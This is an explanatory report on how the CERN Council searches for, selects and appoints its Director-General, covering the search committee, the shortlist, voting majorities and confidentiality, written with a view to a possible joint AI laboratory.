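# How the CERN Council selects and reappoints its Director-General, and what the procedure would offer a joint AI laboratory

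## CERN, its Council and the Director-General's job

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is an intergovernmental laboratory for particle physics near Geneva, on the Swiss-French border. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), is an underground ring that collides protons at very high energy so that physicists can study the basic constituents of matter. Twenty-five Member States govern CERN and provide most of its funding. Their representatives form the CERN Council, the organisation's highest authority, which appoints a Director-General, usually for five years, to run the laboratory. Fabiola Gianotti, an Italian physicist, held the post for two terms; Mark Thomson, a British physicist, took over on 1 January 2026. People who want several states to found a joint laboratory for advanced AI often cite CERN as the model, and such a laboratory would also need a head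 whom those states could accept.

### Purpose and size

Twelve states signed CERN's founding treaty, the Convention, in 1953, and it took effect on 29 September 1954. Favre, a member of CERN's Legal Service, writes in *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN* that the founders wanted to restore Europe's standing in science after the Second World War and to have European states collaborate peacefully. The name CERN comes from the initials of the Conseil européen pour la Recherche nucléaire, the body that drafted the treaty.

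Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1971), the revised text of CERN's treaty, sets out the organisation's purpose. CERN exists so that European states can work together on nuclear physics of a "pure scientific and fundamental" kind and on other work closely tied to it. It may have "no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. It must confine itself to building and running laboratories for research on high-energy particles, and to organising and sponsoring international co-operation in the subject. A Director-General who wanted to take the laboratory well outside particle physics would need an amendment to the treaty, which every Member State must accept in writing under Article X. No Member State has to hand over information if it considers that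 doing so would harm its own security.

The membership has doubled since the founding. Slovenia became the 25th Member State in June 2025, and CERN's *Our Member States* lists eleven Associate Member States, among them India, Brazil and Ukraine, which pay smaller contributions and have no vote. At the end of 2025 CERN's own budget paid for the equivalent of 2,575 full-time staff, according to the appendices of CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). CERN also had 1,235 fellows and graduates, and 12,639 "users", scientists and engineers who work on the experiments but are employed by a university or institute at home. The main volume of the same *Annual Progress Report* (2026) puts CERN's revenue for the year at 1,438 million Swiss francs, including 1,227.5 million from Member States, and its spending at 1,398 million.

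Each state's contribution to CERN is based on its national income. In 2026 Germany pays 20.4% of the total (about 252 million francs), the United Kingdom 15.1%, France 13.0%, Italy 9.6% and Estonia 0.17% (about 2 million francs). Despite this difference, Germany and Estonia each have one vote in the Council.

### The Council

A Member State sends one or two delegates to the Council. The Convention has no rule about their background, but CERN's *Our Governance* describes a custom that one comes from the government's administration and the other represents the country's scientific interests. Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* identifies one Dutch delegate as Raimond Snellings, a professor at Utrecht and member of Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics. The two delegates share their country's single vote, so if the ministry and the physics community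 disagree, they have to settle the matter between themselves before the Council votes.

The Council's Rules of Procedure, which took effect on 1 July 2023 (CERN, 2023), set out in detail how it works. Nobody whom CERN employs or pays may serve as a delegate, which keeps the Director-General's subordinates out of the body that appoints and supervises the Director-General. The ban does not cover unpaid users, so a scientist delegate may well do research on a CERN experiment. A state cannot vote by proxy, and it loses its vote if its unpaid contributions exceed those due for the current year and the year before combined. The Council can restore the vote if the failure to pay was beyond the state's control.

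Most Council decisions need only a simple majority of the states that vote, though in practice the Council seeks near-unanimity. Appointing a Director-General is one of the exceptions and requires a two-thirds majority of all Member States.

The Council elects its President for one year and may re-elect the same person twice, so no one can hold the post for more than three consecutive years. It normally chooses a delegate, who gives up that seat on election and must then act impartially and take direction only from the Council as a whole. The Council elected the current President, the Greek physicist Costas Fountas, for a term that began on 1 January 2025. Fountas had been a Vice-President since 2022 and had held leading roles in CMS, one of the large LHC experiments. Because a Director-General's term is usually five years, one who serves in full will work under at least two Presidents.

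The Council meets in three kinds of session. Anyone may attend the Open Council. The Restricted Council admits delegates with one adviser per state, representatives of the Associate Member States, senior CERN managers and a few others. The Closed Council handles elections and appointments. Delegates attend it without advisers, joined by the President, the Vice-Presidents, the Director-General, the chairs of three committees and anyone the President invites. Minutes of the Closed Council record only conclusions, unless the Council agrees otherwise, and papers on elections and appointments are in principle confidential. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about how a Director-General is chosen, but very little about what delegates said in any particular case.

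### The two committees

Two standing committees advise the Council on almost all matters of substance. One, the Scientific Policy Committee, judges the scientific merit of the work physicists propose to do at CERN and recommends a programme. The committee elects its own members, and the Council then appoints them. They are scientists chosen for their eminence, without regard to nationality, and some come from countries outside CERN's membership. The agenda for the Council's June 2026 session lists Professor P. Burrows as the committee's chair (CERN, 2026). The committee also picks some members of the group that searches for Director-General candidates.

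The Finance Committee consists of officials from national administrations. It advises on contributions, budget and spending and, as Favre notes, approves the award of contracts. Member States' contributions count in its votes in a way that they do not in the Council's. To recommend the progress report for 2025, the committee needed a simple majority of the states voting, plus the support of states that pay at least 51% of all Member States' contributions. The Council needed only the simple majority to approve it. On the 2026 scale, Germany, the United Kingdom and France together pay 48.5%, so those three and one more state that pays as much as Hungary could block a recommendation under that rule.

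The largest payers can delay a financial decision and force a rewrite, but they cannot block it indefinitely. If a proposal needs the Finance Committee's support and does not get it, the Council discusses the proposal and sends it back for another round. If the committee refuses a second time, the Council may vote anyway. The largest payers have no comparable power in a vote on a Director-General, because each state's vote counts equally, whatever it pays.

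### What the Director-General may and may not do

Under Article VI of CERN's Convention, the Director-General is the organisation's chief executive officer and legal representative. The Convention refers to "Directors-General" because it allows for several laboratories, each with its own chief, but CERN today has only one Director-General. The Council can delegate further authority to the post by a two-thirds majority of all Member States. The Director-General has authority over staff and visiting researchers, who outnumber staff several times over.

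The Director-General also proposes the members of the senior team, and the Council appoints them. In 2026 the team consists of five directors, who cover accelerators, research, finance, site operations and stakeholder relations, plus a chief information officer and thirteen heads of department. In choosing a Director-General, delegates are therefore also choosing who will nominate most of the people running CERN for the next several years.

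The Director-General attends every Council meeting but has no vote. The post also carries the title of Secretary of the Council, which brings a good deal of influence over what the delegates see and when. Under CERN's rules, the President draws up the agenda in consultation with the Director-General, after discussion in a small steering group that includes the Director-General. The Council decides matters of substance on written proposals from the Director-General, the President or someone the Council has asked to write one. The right to draft these proposals probably gives the Director-General more influence than a vote would, since the Council already has 25 votes. A Member State that wants to submit its own paper must send a detailed request to the President and the Director-General a month ahead.

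Member States can propose amendments to a paper, return it to its author or postpone the item, and the two committees have usually reviewed the important papers first. CERN's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026), the record of the June 2026 meeting, shows how management and the Council divide the work. The Council approved the second revision of the management's strategy and objectives for 2026–2030. Thomson presented a financial and scientific plan for 2027–2031, and the Council approved its overall strategy and the draft budget for 2027 on the recommendation of both committees. It accepted the 2025 accounts and discharged the Director-General of responsibility for them. It also approved the content of an exchange of letters with Cyprus, then authorised the Director-General to sign it.

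Article VI.4 sets the remaining limit, which concerns loyalty. It makes the responsibilities of the Director-General and the staff "exclusively international in character". In their work, they may not seek or accept instructions from any government or other authority outside CERN. Member States must respect that independence and not try to influence them.

The Council is made up of government delegates, and as a body it can direct the Director-General, but no individual member can. A German or British official may argue for a national interest in the Council chamber but may not give the Director-General instructions afterwards, and a Director-General who took them would be in breach too. Article VI sets no penalty for a government that tries. Under Article XIII, two-thirds of the Member States can end the membership of a state that fails in its obligations, but it is hard to imagine them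 doing so over an attempt to instruct the Director-General. Much of the protection has to come from the Director-General's character, and from the knowledge that no single state could have made the appointment.

### The plan a Director-General inherits

The Council uses the European Strategy for Particle Physics to decide what CERN should build next. The Strategy sets priorities for the whole field in Europe, and the Council revises it every several years, most recently in 2020 and on 22 May 2026. CERN's *Council Resolution on the 2026 Update of the European Strategy* (2026) cites as its legal basis the clause in Article II on organising and sponsoring international co-operation, which covers work both inside and outside CERN's laboratory.

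Updating the European Strategy takes years and starts among physicists. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) reports that the latest round began in March 2024 and drew more than 260 written submissions. The European Strategy Group oversaw the process, and the Council adopted the result in Budapest. The highest priority in the medium term is to finish upgrading the LHC so that it produces many more collisions, and to exploit it fully. For the longer term, the Strategy's preferred option is the FCC-ee, an electron-positron collider in a new ring 90.7 kilometres around, which would measure the Higgs boson and other particles very precisely. The Strategy Group declined to rank the alternatives, but it advised looking first at reduced versions of the same project if the full machine proves impossible.

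The Council has named the FCC-ee as its preferred collider and aims to decide in 2028 whether to build it. It has left most of the preparation to CERN's management, which is to open funding talks with member and non-member governments and the European Union, work out a viable financial plan, report every year, and give national governments the information they need to decide. Thomson said CERN's task was "to steer this unprecedented project towards a decision by the CERN Council". The project office for the new collider reports directly to the Director-General. The Director-General will therefore have a large say in which version of the collider the delegates vote on, at what price and with which partners.

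The Strategy and the Director-General's term follow different timetables. The Council chose Thomson on 6 November 2024, eight months after the Strategy round opened and eighteen months before it closed. Delegates already had the 2020 update, which made a "Higgs factory", a collider that produces large numbers of Higgs bosons from electrons and positrons, the top priority after the LHC, but the Strategy had not yet named the FCC-ee as that collider. The 2028 decision, if it comes on time, will fall in the third year of Thomson's term. The LHC is due to run until 2041, by which time three five-year terms, including the present one, will have ended.

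## How the search committee is formed and draws up a shortlist

The search for a Director-General starts about 21 months before the new term. In 2014, 2019 and 2024 the Council opened it at its March session and had settled on one person by early November, more than a year before the term began. Between those dates, the Council appointed a Search Committee, approved a description of the person it was looking for and advertised the post. The committee then shortlisted three candidates for the delegates to choose from.

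### The governing document

A Council document, CERN/2329, sets out the procedure separately from the rules for the Council's ordinary business. Under CERN's current Rules of Procedure, Member States' right to amend papers does not extend to elections and appointments, which follow their own procedures. A government that misses the nomination stage therefore cannot add a candidate later through an ordinary amendment.

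The Council has revised CERN/2329 repeatedly. Library catalogues list two revised versions from 2011, one of them CERN (2011), then a change to Article 2 in 2012 and Rev.3 in 2014. More changes followed the 2014 search. The June 2015 timetable, CERN's *Council* (2015), allotted five minutes to "technical amendments". The September agenda, also titled *Council* (2015), expanded the item to include a summary of the Search Committee's work, a white paper and a set of proposed amendments. A draft agenda from CERN (2015) lists Rev.4 for approval in December.

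Rev.5, the version in force for the 2024 search, dates from March 2023. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Eleventh Session of the Council* (2023) records that the Council approved it on the same day it received the report of a working group that had reviewed the procedure. The search opened a year later, so delegates had settled the rules before anyone could apply. The Council's session records show what it did under each version but do not quote the text, so they would not show a rule that was never used.

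### Who sits on the committee

The Scientific Policy Committee has to act first because it elects four of the Search Committee's members. It set aside 80 minutes of a restricted session on 19 March 2024 for this election, according to the programme in CERN's *Scientific Policy Committee* (2024). Two days later, the Council established the full Search Committee in closed session.

Under the Scientific Policy Committee's terms of reference (CERN, 2023), the sitting Director-General may attend the committee's restricted sessions, but the Member States' scientific delegates, who observe its normal meetings, may not. This hardly mattered in 2024, since Gianotti was near the end of her second term. But a Director-General who wanted another term would have the right to attend while the committee chose some of the people who would assess the candidates.

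The table shows the last three committees. The names come from CERN's *Hundred and Seventieth Session of Council* (2014), *Hundred and Ninety-Second Session of the Council* (2019) and *Two-Hundred-and-Sixteenth Session of the Council* (2024).

| Seat | 2014 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President of the Council | Zalewska | Bassler | Rabinovici |
| Vice-Presidents of the Council | Césarsky, Van Doninck | Gaardhøje (Schieck from 1 July), Levai | Laenen, Fountas |
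| Chair of the Finance Committee | Jamieson | Malmberg | Salzarulo |
| Chair of the Scientific Policy Committee | Nakada | Ellis | Montgomery |
| Chosen by the Scientific Policy Committee | Diemoz, Ellis, Elsen, Gavela | Biscari, Heinemann, Martinelli, Montgomery | Blaum, Kado, Monroe, Schune |
| External members chosen by the Council | Dijkgraaf | Sette | Eerola, Schober |
| Human resources expert, without a vote | none | none | Brazil |
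| Voting members | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The first four rows list ex officio seats, which belong to whoever holds the office. In 2019 the committee's membership therefore changed in the middle of the search, when Jens Jørgen Gaardhøje's term as Vice-President ended on 30 June and his successor, Jochen Schieck, took over his seat the next day. The Council made its choice about four months later.

The external members have mostly been people who run research institutions elsewhere. Robbert Dijkgraaf was director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and Francesco Sette headed the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility, an X-ray laboratory in Grenoble. The 2019 record doesn't label Sette as an external member, but it lists him in the same position as Dijkgraaf in 2014. In 2024 the Council chose two external members: Paula Eerola, a particle physicist who led Finland's research funding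 agency, and Helmut Schober, head of the European Spallation Source, a neutron laboratory in Sweden. All four knew from experience what running a large scientific institution involves, which a professor on the committee might not.

The second external seat and the human resources expert are the only visible changes to the committee's structure in ten years. The 2019 committee, formed after Rev.4, had the same structure as the 2014 committee, so both changes probably came with Rev.5. The expert was Fiona Brazil, head of human resources at the European Southern Observatory, an intergovernmental astronomy organisation. She could advise on how to interview and compare candidates, but she had no vote on which ones went forward.

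### How far scientists lead the search

Nearly all the search committee's members have been working or former physicists or astrophysicists: nine of ten in 2014, nine of ten in 2019 and ten of the eleven voting members in 2024. The exception each time was the chair of the Finance Committee. One of these chairs, Laurent Salzarulo, has a doctorate, but he had his seat as chair of a committee of national officials.

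The balance is much more even when members are grouped by how they got their seats. In every search, four members (the President, the two Vice-Presidents and the chair of the Finance Committee) had come up through a state delegation. Five owed their seats to the Scientific Policy Committee (the four it elected and its chair, whom the Council appoints on the committee's recommendation). The Council chose the remaining one or two directly. The scientists' nominees therefore made up half of the Search Committee in 2014 and 2019, and slightly less than half in 2024.

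The Council's session records do not state what majority the Search Committee needs to agree a shortlist. If a simple majority is enough, neither the five members nominated by scientists nor the four from state delegations could have approved a shortlist on their own. In 2024, the four delegation members and both external members together could have outvoted the five. In 2014 and 2019, the delegation and external members together would have tied with the five.

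It seems unlikely that the committee ever divided like this, but its work is confidential, so outsiders would not know. Most of the members who came through delegations were physicists. Ursula Bassler, the President in 2019, had been a Council delegate since 2015, but Scientific Computing World's *Dr Ursula Bassler elected next President CERN Council* also mentions her time on the committee that reviews the LHC experiments. Costas Fountas, the CMS physicist, became Greece's scientific delegate in 2016, according to CERN. A government had to pick each of them before the Council could elect them, but other physicists would still have regarded them as colleagues.

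National interests may also enter through both routes. In 2024 the four members from delegations came from Israel, the Netherlands, Greece and Switzerland. The four chosen by the Scientific Policy Committee all worked in Germany, France or the United Kingdom, the three largest contributors to CERN's budget. Members of that committee must act in a personal capacity and represent no state, and presumably so must the people it elects to the Search Committee. Still, a large country with no officer on the Council may have several of its physicists on the Search Committee.

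The Scientific Policy Committee has some ties to the Council. Under the 2023 terms, a panel of seven proposes one candidate to the Council for each vacancy on the committee. The committee picks three of the panel's members. The other four are a former President of the Council, who chairs the panel, a former Director-General, and former heads of two bodies that represent European particle physicists. A former Director-General can therefore help choose the scientists who will later elect part of a Search Committee. Member States may suggest candidates, but members of their Council delegations may not serve on the Scientific Policy Committee.

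Some people have also served on two search committees in different roles. Keith Ellis sat on the 2014 committee as an elected member and on the 2019 committee as chair of the Scientific Policy Committee. Hugh Montgomery did the same in 2019 and 2024. Returning members bring some experience of earlier searches, but Ellis also helped to assess Gianotti twice. The 2023 terms make it harder to serve twice in this way, because appointed members of the Scientific Policy Committee now serve a single four-year period and searches are usually five years apart.

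Some members of the search committee have later stood for Director-General or joined the directorate. Tatsuya Nakada chaired the committee that shortlisted Gianotti in 2014 and was one of her two rivals in 2019. Eckhard Elsen, who also sat on the 2014 committee, became her Director for Research and Computing. CERN's *Hundred and Seventy-Seventh Session of Council* (2015) records that the Council unanimously approved his appointment, along with the rest of her team. Nothing suggests that either man acted improperly. Few people know enough about running a particle physics laboratory to judge the candidates, and many of them are also plausible candidates or directors themselves. Barring committee members from senior posts for some years would prevent this overlap, but it would also discourage some of the best-qualified people from serving on the committee.

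The search is scientist-led in the sense that scientists compare the candidates and decide which of them the Council will see. But they do not run it independently of governments. The Council creates the committee, fills some of its seats directly, and approves the criteria at the same session, before the committee starts work.

### The profile and the advertisement

When it set up the committee in each of the three searches, the Council approved a detailed qualification profile, the text of the advertisement, and the places where the advertisement would appear. Delegates therefore have to agree on what they want before they see a list of candidates. This makes it harder to write the criteria around a favourite, but still possible, since governments may already know who intends to apply.

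The first of three requirements in CERN's 2024 vacancy notice was outstanding expertise and a high reputation in particle physics or a closely related field. This requirement is the main reason the post goes to scientists, whoever sits on the committee. A career diplomat, a former minister with no scientific record or the head of a large company could not meet it, however strong their other qualifications. The committee has to decide which fields count as "closely related". A nuclear physicist would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether someone who had spent a career on X-ray sources would.

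Candidates also had to show that they had successfully managed "a large-scale project or a large organisation". Particle physics experiments can have thousands of members, so a physicist who had led one of the big LHC experiments, as Gianotti had before she became Director-General, could meet this requirement without having run a laboratory. But the leader of an experiment has to rely largely on persuasion, because most of its members work for other employers. Someone who has run a national laboratory is more likely to have managed a payroll and a site and dealt with a ministry. The notice did not give priority to either kind of experience.

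The third requirement was the ability to lead CERN scientifically and as a manager, represent it to governments, and build consensus within the organisation, among the Member States and internationally. These abilities matter a great deal at CERN because the Director-General needs the support of states that disagree about money. They are much harder to judge from a CV than a publication record or the size of a budget, so the committee must rely on interviews, references and what its members already know about the candidates. In a small field they probably know a lot, which helps insiders and may count against an able candidate from further away.

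The Director-General's listed duties were to carry out the approved scientific programme, with emphasis on getting the most out of the LHC and its upgrade, and to oversee budgets, resources and staff. The Director-General would also put the European Strategy into practice together with national laboratories, develop options for CERN's long-term programme, and make sure that CERN's work met legal, ethical and safety standards.

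The notice did not mention the proposed new collider and referred only to "fundamental decisions about its future". The Council approved the wording at the same session as the timetable for updating the European Strategy, so asking for a supporter of one particular machine would have prejudged the update. A candidate's view of the collider was therefore not a published criterion, but the committee could ask about it, and delegates could weigh the answers when choosing.

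Applicants had to send a letter of interest and a detailed CV to the Council Secretariat before 31 May 2024, ten weeks after the Council approved the text. The notice set no condition on nationality and required no government nomination or letter of support. It offered the post for a "single fixed period" of five years from 1 January 2026, and the person chosen could have a position at CERN during 2025 to get to know the organisation.

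### Applications and government backing

Anyone who meets the criteria can apply, but governments can also put names forward. The clearest evidence is CERN's *Hundred and Seventy-First Session of Council* (2014), the record of a June 2014 meeting about three months into the search. Nakada, the Search Committee's chair, presented a preliminary list of qualified candidates to the delegates in closed session. The Belgian, Norwegian and Swedish delegations proposed more names. After a discussion, the Council decided by consensus to close the list with those names included.

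The Council then told the committee to produce a shortlist of three by early August. It asked delegates to keep 4 November free for a special session in case they could not agree on one candidate in September.

The governments in this episode could get a person considered but could not put them on the shortlist, because the committee still had to reduce the combined list to three. The Council decided by consensus, which at CERN means that no Member State objected, so the other delegations were apparently willing to let three governments add candidates at that point. The record does not include the names of the added candidates or show whether any of them reached the final three.

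Good candidates may not apply on their own initiative, particularly if they already run a laboratory, and a delegation can encourage them to stand or tell the committee about someone it has overlooked. States that have had a chance to propose people also have less reason to complain about the shortlist. But when a delegation names a candidate in front of the whole Council, committee members who hold office in the Council know which government wants that person, and they have to work with that government on other business.

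It is unclear whether delegations still have this opportunity. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024) and *Two-Hundred-and-Eighteenth Session of the Council* (2024), the records for June and September 2024, contain no item on the search, and neither does its *Hundred and Ninety-Fourth Session of the Council* (2019), the record for September 2019. The Council may have dropped the June discussion when it revised the procedure in 2015 or 2023, or it may have continued to hold such discussions but stopped publishing them.

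Governments can also help a candidate by paying for travel, arranging meetings and lobbying other governments. The British government campaigned openly for Thomson in 2024. The Convention's ban on government instructions covers a serving Director-General and does not stop a state from supporting an applicant. An applicant without such support can still reach the committee by sending a letter and a CV, but may not have an equal chance, since the delegates who receive the shortlist will have heard much more about a candidate backed by a government.

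### Three names

The committee has shortlisted three candidates each time. In 2014 the Council set the number. In 2019 Gianotti, although already Director-General, was shortlisted alongside Norbert Holtkamp and Nakada, according to *CERN Council appoints Fabiola Gianotti for second term of office* (2019), a report by GARR, Italy's research and education network. The 2024 committee also put forward three people, according to Physics World's *UK particle physicist Mark Thomson selected as next CERN boss*.

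The longer the shortlist, the less of the decision the committee makes itself. If it put forward a single name, the scientists and Council officers on the committee would in effect appoint the Director-General, and delegates could only accept or refuse. A list of ten would leave most of the comparison to delegates, some of whom are ministry officials with no background in physics. A shortlist of three lets the committee exclude anyone it thinks unfit and still gives the states a real choice. A state can also vote against one candidate without rejecting the committee's work.

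Delegates can weigh the committee's opinion of the three candidates against the candidates' own CVs and statements. In library catalogues, the entries related to CERN (2015), a summary of the 2014 committee's activities, include Council papers from 2007 and 2014 that contain these documents. The vacancy notice leaves plans for the laboratory open, and the statements give each candidate a chance to set them out.

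In 2014 the shortlist was due in early August, which gave delegations several weeks to study it and consult at home before the September session. They did not settle on a candidate until the reserve date in November. Five years later the Council planned for November from the start. CERN's *Summary of the Council decisions since the last Open Session* (2019), slides that Bassler presented that June, lists a special session on 6 November "to converge on a single candidate".

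## How the Council votes

The Council appoints a Director-General through two decisions about five weeks apart. At a special session in early November, it chooses one of the three shortlisted candidates, a step CERN calls selection or convergence. At its regular session in December, it votes on whether to appoint that candidate. Only the December vote has a basis in the Convention, which covers appointment and dismissal but not selection.

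CERN used a similar two-step process in the early 1990s. Europhysics News (1992) reported that the Committee of Council had proposed Chris Llewellyn Smith, the head of physics at Oxford, and that he would become Director-General on 1 January 1994 if the Council endorsed him in December. The Council discontinued the committee in 2003 and took over its functions, so it now carries out both steps itself.

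Between the selection in November and the appointment in December, a delegate whose candidate lost can report to the ministry at home, and the ministry can decide to support the winner. The new Director-General may then start with wider backing than the first ballot would have suggested. But CERN announces the name on the day of the selection, so a delegation that still objects in December would be trying to undo a public announcement. The Council therefore makes most of the choice in November. In 2014, 2019 and 2024, it appointed the person it had selected.

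### Gianotti's selection in 2014

In 2014 the Council hoped to choose a Director-General at its September session, but it needed the reserve date of 4 November. CERN Council's *Hundred and Seventy-Second Session of Council* (2014), the public record of the September meeting, covers business from pension schemes to Pakistan's associate membership but has no item on the Director-General. The delegates may have interviewed the candidates, discussed them or taken ballots that produced no winner.

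The Council chose Gianotti on 4 November 2014. CERN (2014) announced the same day that "Council rapidly converged in favour of Dr Gianotti". The web page for the meeting, CERN Council's *Hundred and Seventy-Third Session of Council* (2014), contains only a link to the press release. CERN gave no numbers, so "rapidly" could mean one ballot with a large majority or several close ones in quick succession. It also describes only the November meeting, since the September session had ended without a choice.

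Agnieszka Zalewska, then President of the Council, explained the choice in a statement that appears in CERN Courier's *CERN Council selects next director-general* (2014). She said that all three candidates had greatly impressed the delegates, and that Gianotti was chosen for her vision of CERN as a world-leading accelerator laboratory and her thorough knowledge of CERN and experimental particle physics. Gianotti had been a research physicist at CERN since 1994. From March 2009 to February 2013 she had led ATLAS, one of the two experiments that discovered the Higgs boson. Zalewska's explanation is believable, but it would fit almost any successful insider, and it doesn't indicate whether the delegates disagreed or about what.

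The formal vote followed on 11 December. *Hundred and Seventy-Fourth Session of Council* (CERN Council, 2014) records that the delegates "unanimously decided to appoint" Gianotti for five years from 1 January 2016. They may not have been unanimous in November, since a state that had preferred one of the other two candidates had little reason to vote against her once the outcome was clear. Some states may also have abstained from the formal vote, as the record gives no tally.

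### What happens inside the November meeting

Neither the Convention nor the Rules of Procedure explains how delegates choose among the three candidates. The Rules refer readers to the Council's website for the separate procedure, CERN/2329. CERN's record of the March 2024 session gives its full number as CERN/2329/C/Rev.5. The Council puts the letter C on papers for its closed sessions, so the text is probably confidential. It isn't publicly known how many ballots the delegates may take, whether the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated after each one, or what majority a candidate needs to win.

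The method for some other Council offices is public. CERN Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Procedure for Future Elections* (2009) revises the rules that a working group that met in 2007 proposed for electing the President, the Vice-Presidents and the heads of several committees. For all these offices, it recommends a selection that ends with one candidate, followed by a formal vote. It does not cover the Director-General, whose appointment needs a larger majority, but it shows how the Council has handled a similar problem.

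To select a President, the delegates hold a secret ballot and the candidate with the fewest votes drops out. They repeat this until two candidates remain, then keep voting until one has a simple majority of the states that vote. A candidate who gets the votes of more than half of all Member States at any stage wins at once. Special rules cover ties for last place. If four candidates get 8, 6, 2 and 2 votes, the last two both withdraw. If they get 6, 4, 3 and 3, the delegates vote again, because the last two together have more votes than the candidate above them. The delegates also vote again if three candidates get 9, 4 and 4, because removing the last two would leave no run-off.

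This method would not be enough on its own to select a Director-General. Suppose that 24 states split 10–8–6 among three candidates, the third drops out, and the run-off ends 13–11. That result would elect a President, but a Director-General needs 16 votes in December, so the winner would have to gain three more states in five weeks.

A harder problem arises when a compromise candidate has few first preferences. Suppose ten states want A, nine want B and five want C. A's supporters would refuse B and B's would refuse A, but all of them would accept C. Only C could get 16 votes, yet C would drop out first. The Council may have a rule to prevent this, or delegates may avoid it by talking before they vote. Under the working group's procedure for choosing the chair of the Scientific Policy Committee, delegates test support with an informal "straw vote" in September. If the candidate seems unlikely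 to win the formal vote in December, the Council asks for another name.

The majority needed for the November selection is also uncertain. The Convention requires a special majority for the appointment but not for the selection, so a simple majority may be enough, though CERN/2329 may set a higher threshold. Even if it doesn't, delegates would be unwise to announce someone who had only a narrow majority, because nine states could then defeat the appointment in December and embarrass the candidate and CERN.

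### Two-thirds of all Member States

Article VI.1(a) of CERN's Convention requires "a two-thirds majority of all the Member States" to appoint a Director-General. Annex 4 of the Rules of Procedure, a table of the majorities for different decisions, repeats the requirement. The Council therefore calculates the two-thirds from its entire membership, including states that abstain, spoil their ballot papers or are absent.

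The number of Member States has changed between selections. CERN had 21 in 2014, after Israel joined that January, 23 in 2019, after Serbia joined in March, and 24 in 2024, after Estonia joined that summer. At its December 2024 session, the Council appointed Thomson and voted to admit Slovenia (CERN Council, *Two-Hundred-and-Twentieth Session of the Council*, 2024), but Slovenia still had to complete its accession and had no vote.

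| Member States | Period | Votes needed to appoint | States that can block | Quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2014 selection | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 23 | 2019 selection | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| 24 | 2024 selection | 16 | 9 | 13 |
| 25 | since June 2025 | 17 | 9 | 13 |

Two-thirds of 23 is 15.33, so a candidate needed 16 votes. The requirement stayed at 16 when Estonia joined, so a candidate in 2024 could lose one more state than a candidate in 2019 and still win. Slovenia's entry then raised the requirement to 17, but it still took nine states to block a candidate.

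Abstentions make the biggest practical difference. If 15 states in a Council of 24 vote for a candidate, three vote against and six abstain, the candidate has 83% of the votes cast but still fails, one vote short of the 16 needed. With the same votes for and against, the candidate would also fail in a Council of 23, where five states would be abstaining. In a Council of 25, a candidate with 16 votes in favour and none against would fail if the other nine states abstained.

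Most of these results would be comfortable victories if the two-thirds were counted only among members present and voting, which is a more common rule. The International Organization for Migration (IOM), a United Nations agency, elects its Director General this way under a clause in its constitution quoted in IOM (2019), so a candidate with fifteen votes against three would win there. CERN itself adopts its budget by two-thirds of the Member States represented and voting.

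An abstention therefore makes it harder to appoint CERN's Director-General, even if the government abstaining has no strong view or only wants to avoid offending either side. A candidate's supporters have reason to win over indifferent states as well as outnumber the hostile ones. But the new Director-General then has the active consent of two-thirds of the governments that pay for the laboratory, which helps when those governments have to approve an expensive plan.

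This majority also makes the rules on attendance more important. CERN does not allow proxy votes, so an absent state cannot have another state vote for it. A state can appoint a substitute for a delegate who cannot attend, so a delegate's illness need not deprive a candidate of a vote. If the President allows a partly remote meeting, a state can vote only if at least one of its delegates is in the room.

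The quorum, the minimum attendance for any discussion or decision, is a majority of the states entitled to vote. In a Council of 25, thirteen states are enough to discuss an appointment, but making one takes seventeen votes. If only seventeen states attend, any one of them can block the appointment.

A state that has lost its vote because of unpaid contributions probably still counts towards the total used for the appointment. The Convention bases the quorum on states "entitled to vote", but the appointment majority on "all the Member States". If that reading is correct, a state without a vote has the same effect as one that votes no. A candidate's supporters would have a reason to help restore its vote, which also requires the approval of two-thirds of all Member States.

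If no candidate gets two-thirds, the Council has time to try again, because the November session is almost fourteen months before the new term starts. If the post becomes vacant in the meantime, Article VI.1(b) lets the Council postpone the appointment for as long as it considers necessary and name an acting Director-General with whatever powers it decides. The Convention sets no special majority for this, so a simple majority of the states voting would presumably be enough. This weakens a blocking minority, since nine states can keep a candidate out of the permanent post, but if they hold out until it is vacant, the other sixteen could choose an acting head without them.

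### Votes and money

CERN's four largest contributors, Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy, together pay 58.1% of the Member States' contributions in 2026. They have four of the 25 votes on the Director-General, or 16%. If they agreed on a candidate, they would need thirteen more states to appoint that person, or five more to block someone else's candidate.

The other 21 states together pay 41.9% of the total, and any seventeen of them could appoint a Director-General over the objections of all four large contributors. The seventeen smallest contributors pay at most 34%. The nine smallest could block an appointment, although together they pay less than Germany alone.

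The rules allow a coalition of small states to outvote all the large ones, but this is improbable. A Director-General whom Germany, Britain, France and Italy had opposed would soon have to ask them for money. They could delay spending plans in the Finance Committee and decline to pay extra for a new collider. As a last resort, a state can leave by giving written notice under Article XII, and its membership normally ends at the close of the following financial year. Smaller states know this and would lose a great deal if a large contributor left.

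But the large contributors can use that influence only by persuading many other governments, and none of them can promise the post to anyone. A candidate backed by Germany still needs the support of sixteen other governments. This gives candidates a reason to visit small member states and to think about what a country with a few dozen particle physicists wants from CERN.

Equal votes can also distort the choice if a state trades its vote for something it wants more. A small state may care less about who runs the laboratory than about contracts for its industry or a Council office for one of its delegates, and a large state has more to offer in exchange. Nothing in CERN's public records suggests that this has happened. The secret ballot makes such a bargain risky for the large state, which can't check how the small state voted.

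### The case for secrecy and its cost

Under Rule 15, the Council decides appointments and reappointments by secret ballot. The two Vice-Presidents verify the count, and the President then announces how many states voted for, voted against or abstained. The minutes record only these totals, whereas for an ordinary open vote they also show how each state voted.

The public doesn't normally see the totals either, because Rule 10 makes the minutes of the Closed Council confidential in principle. Recipients may share them only with others who need them for their work. Rule 18 normally keeps the discussion out of the minutes, but CERN archives the audio recordings it makes to help the minute-writers, so historians may one day hear the debate. Under Rule 19, the President has sole authority over public information about a session, after consulting the Director-General.

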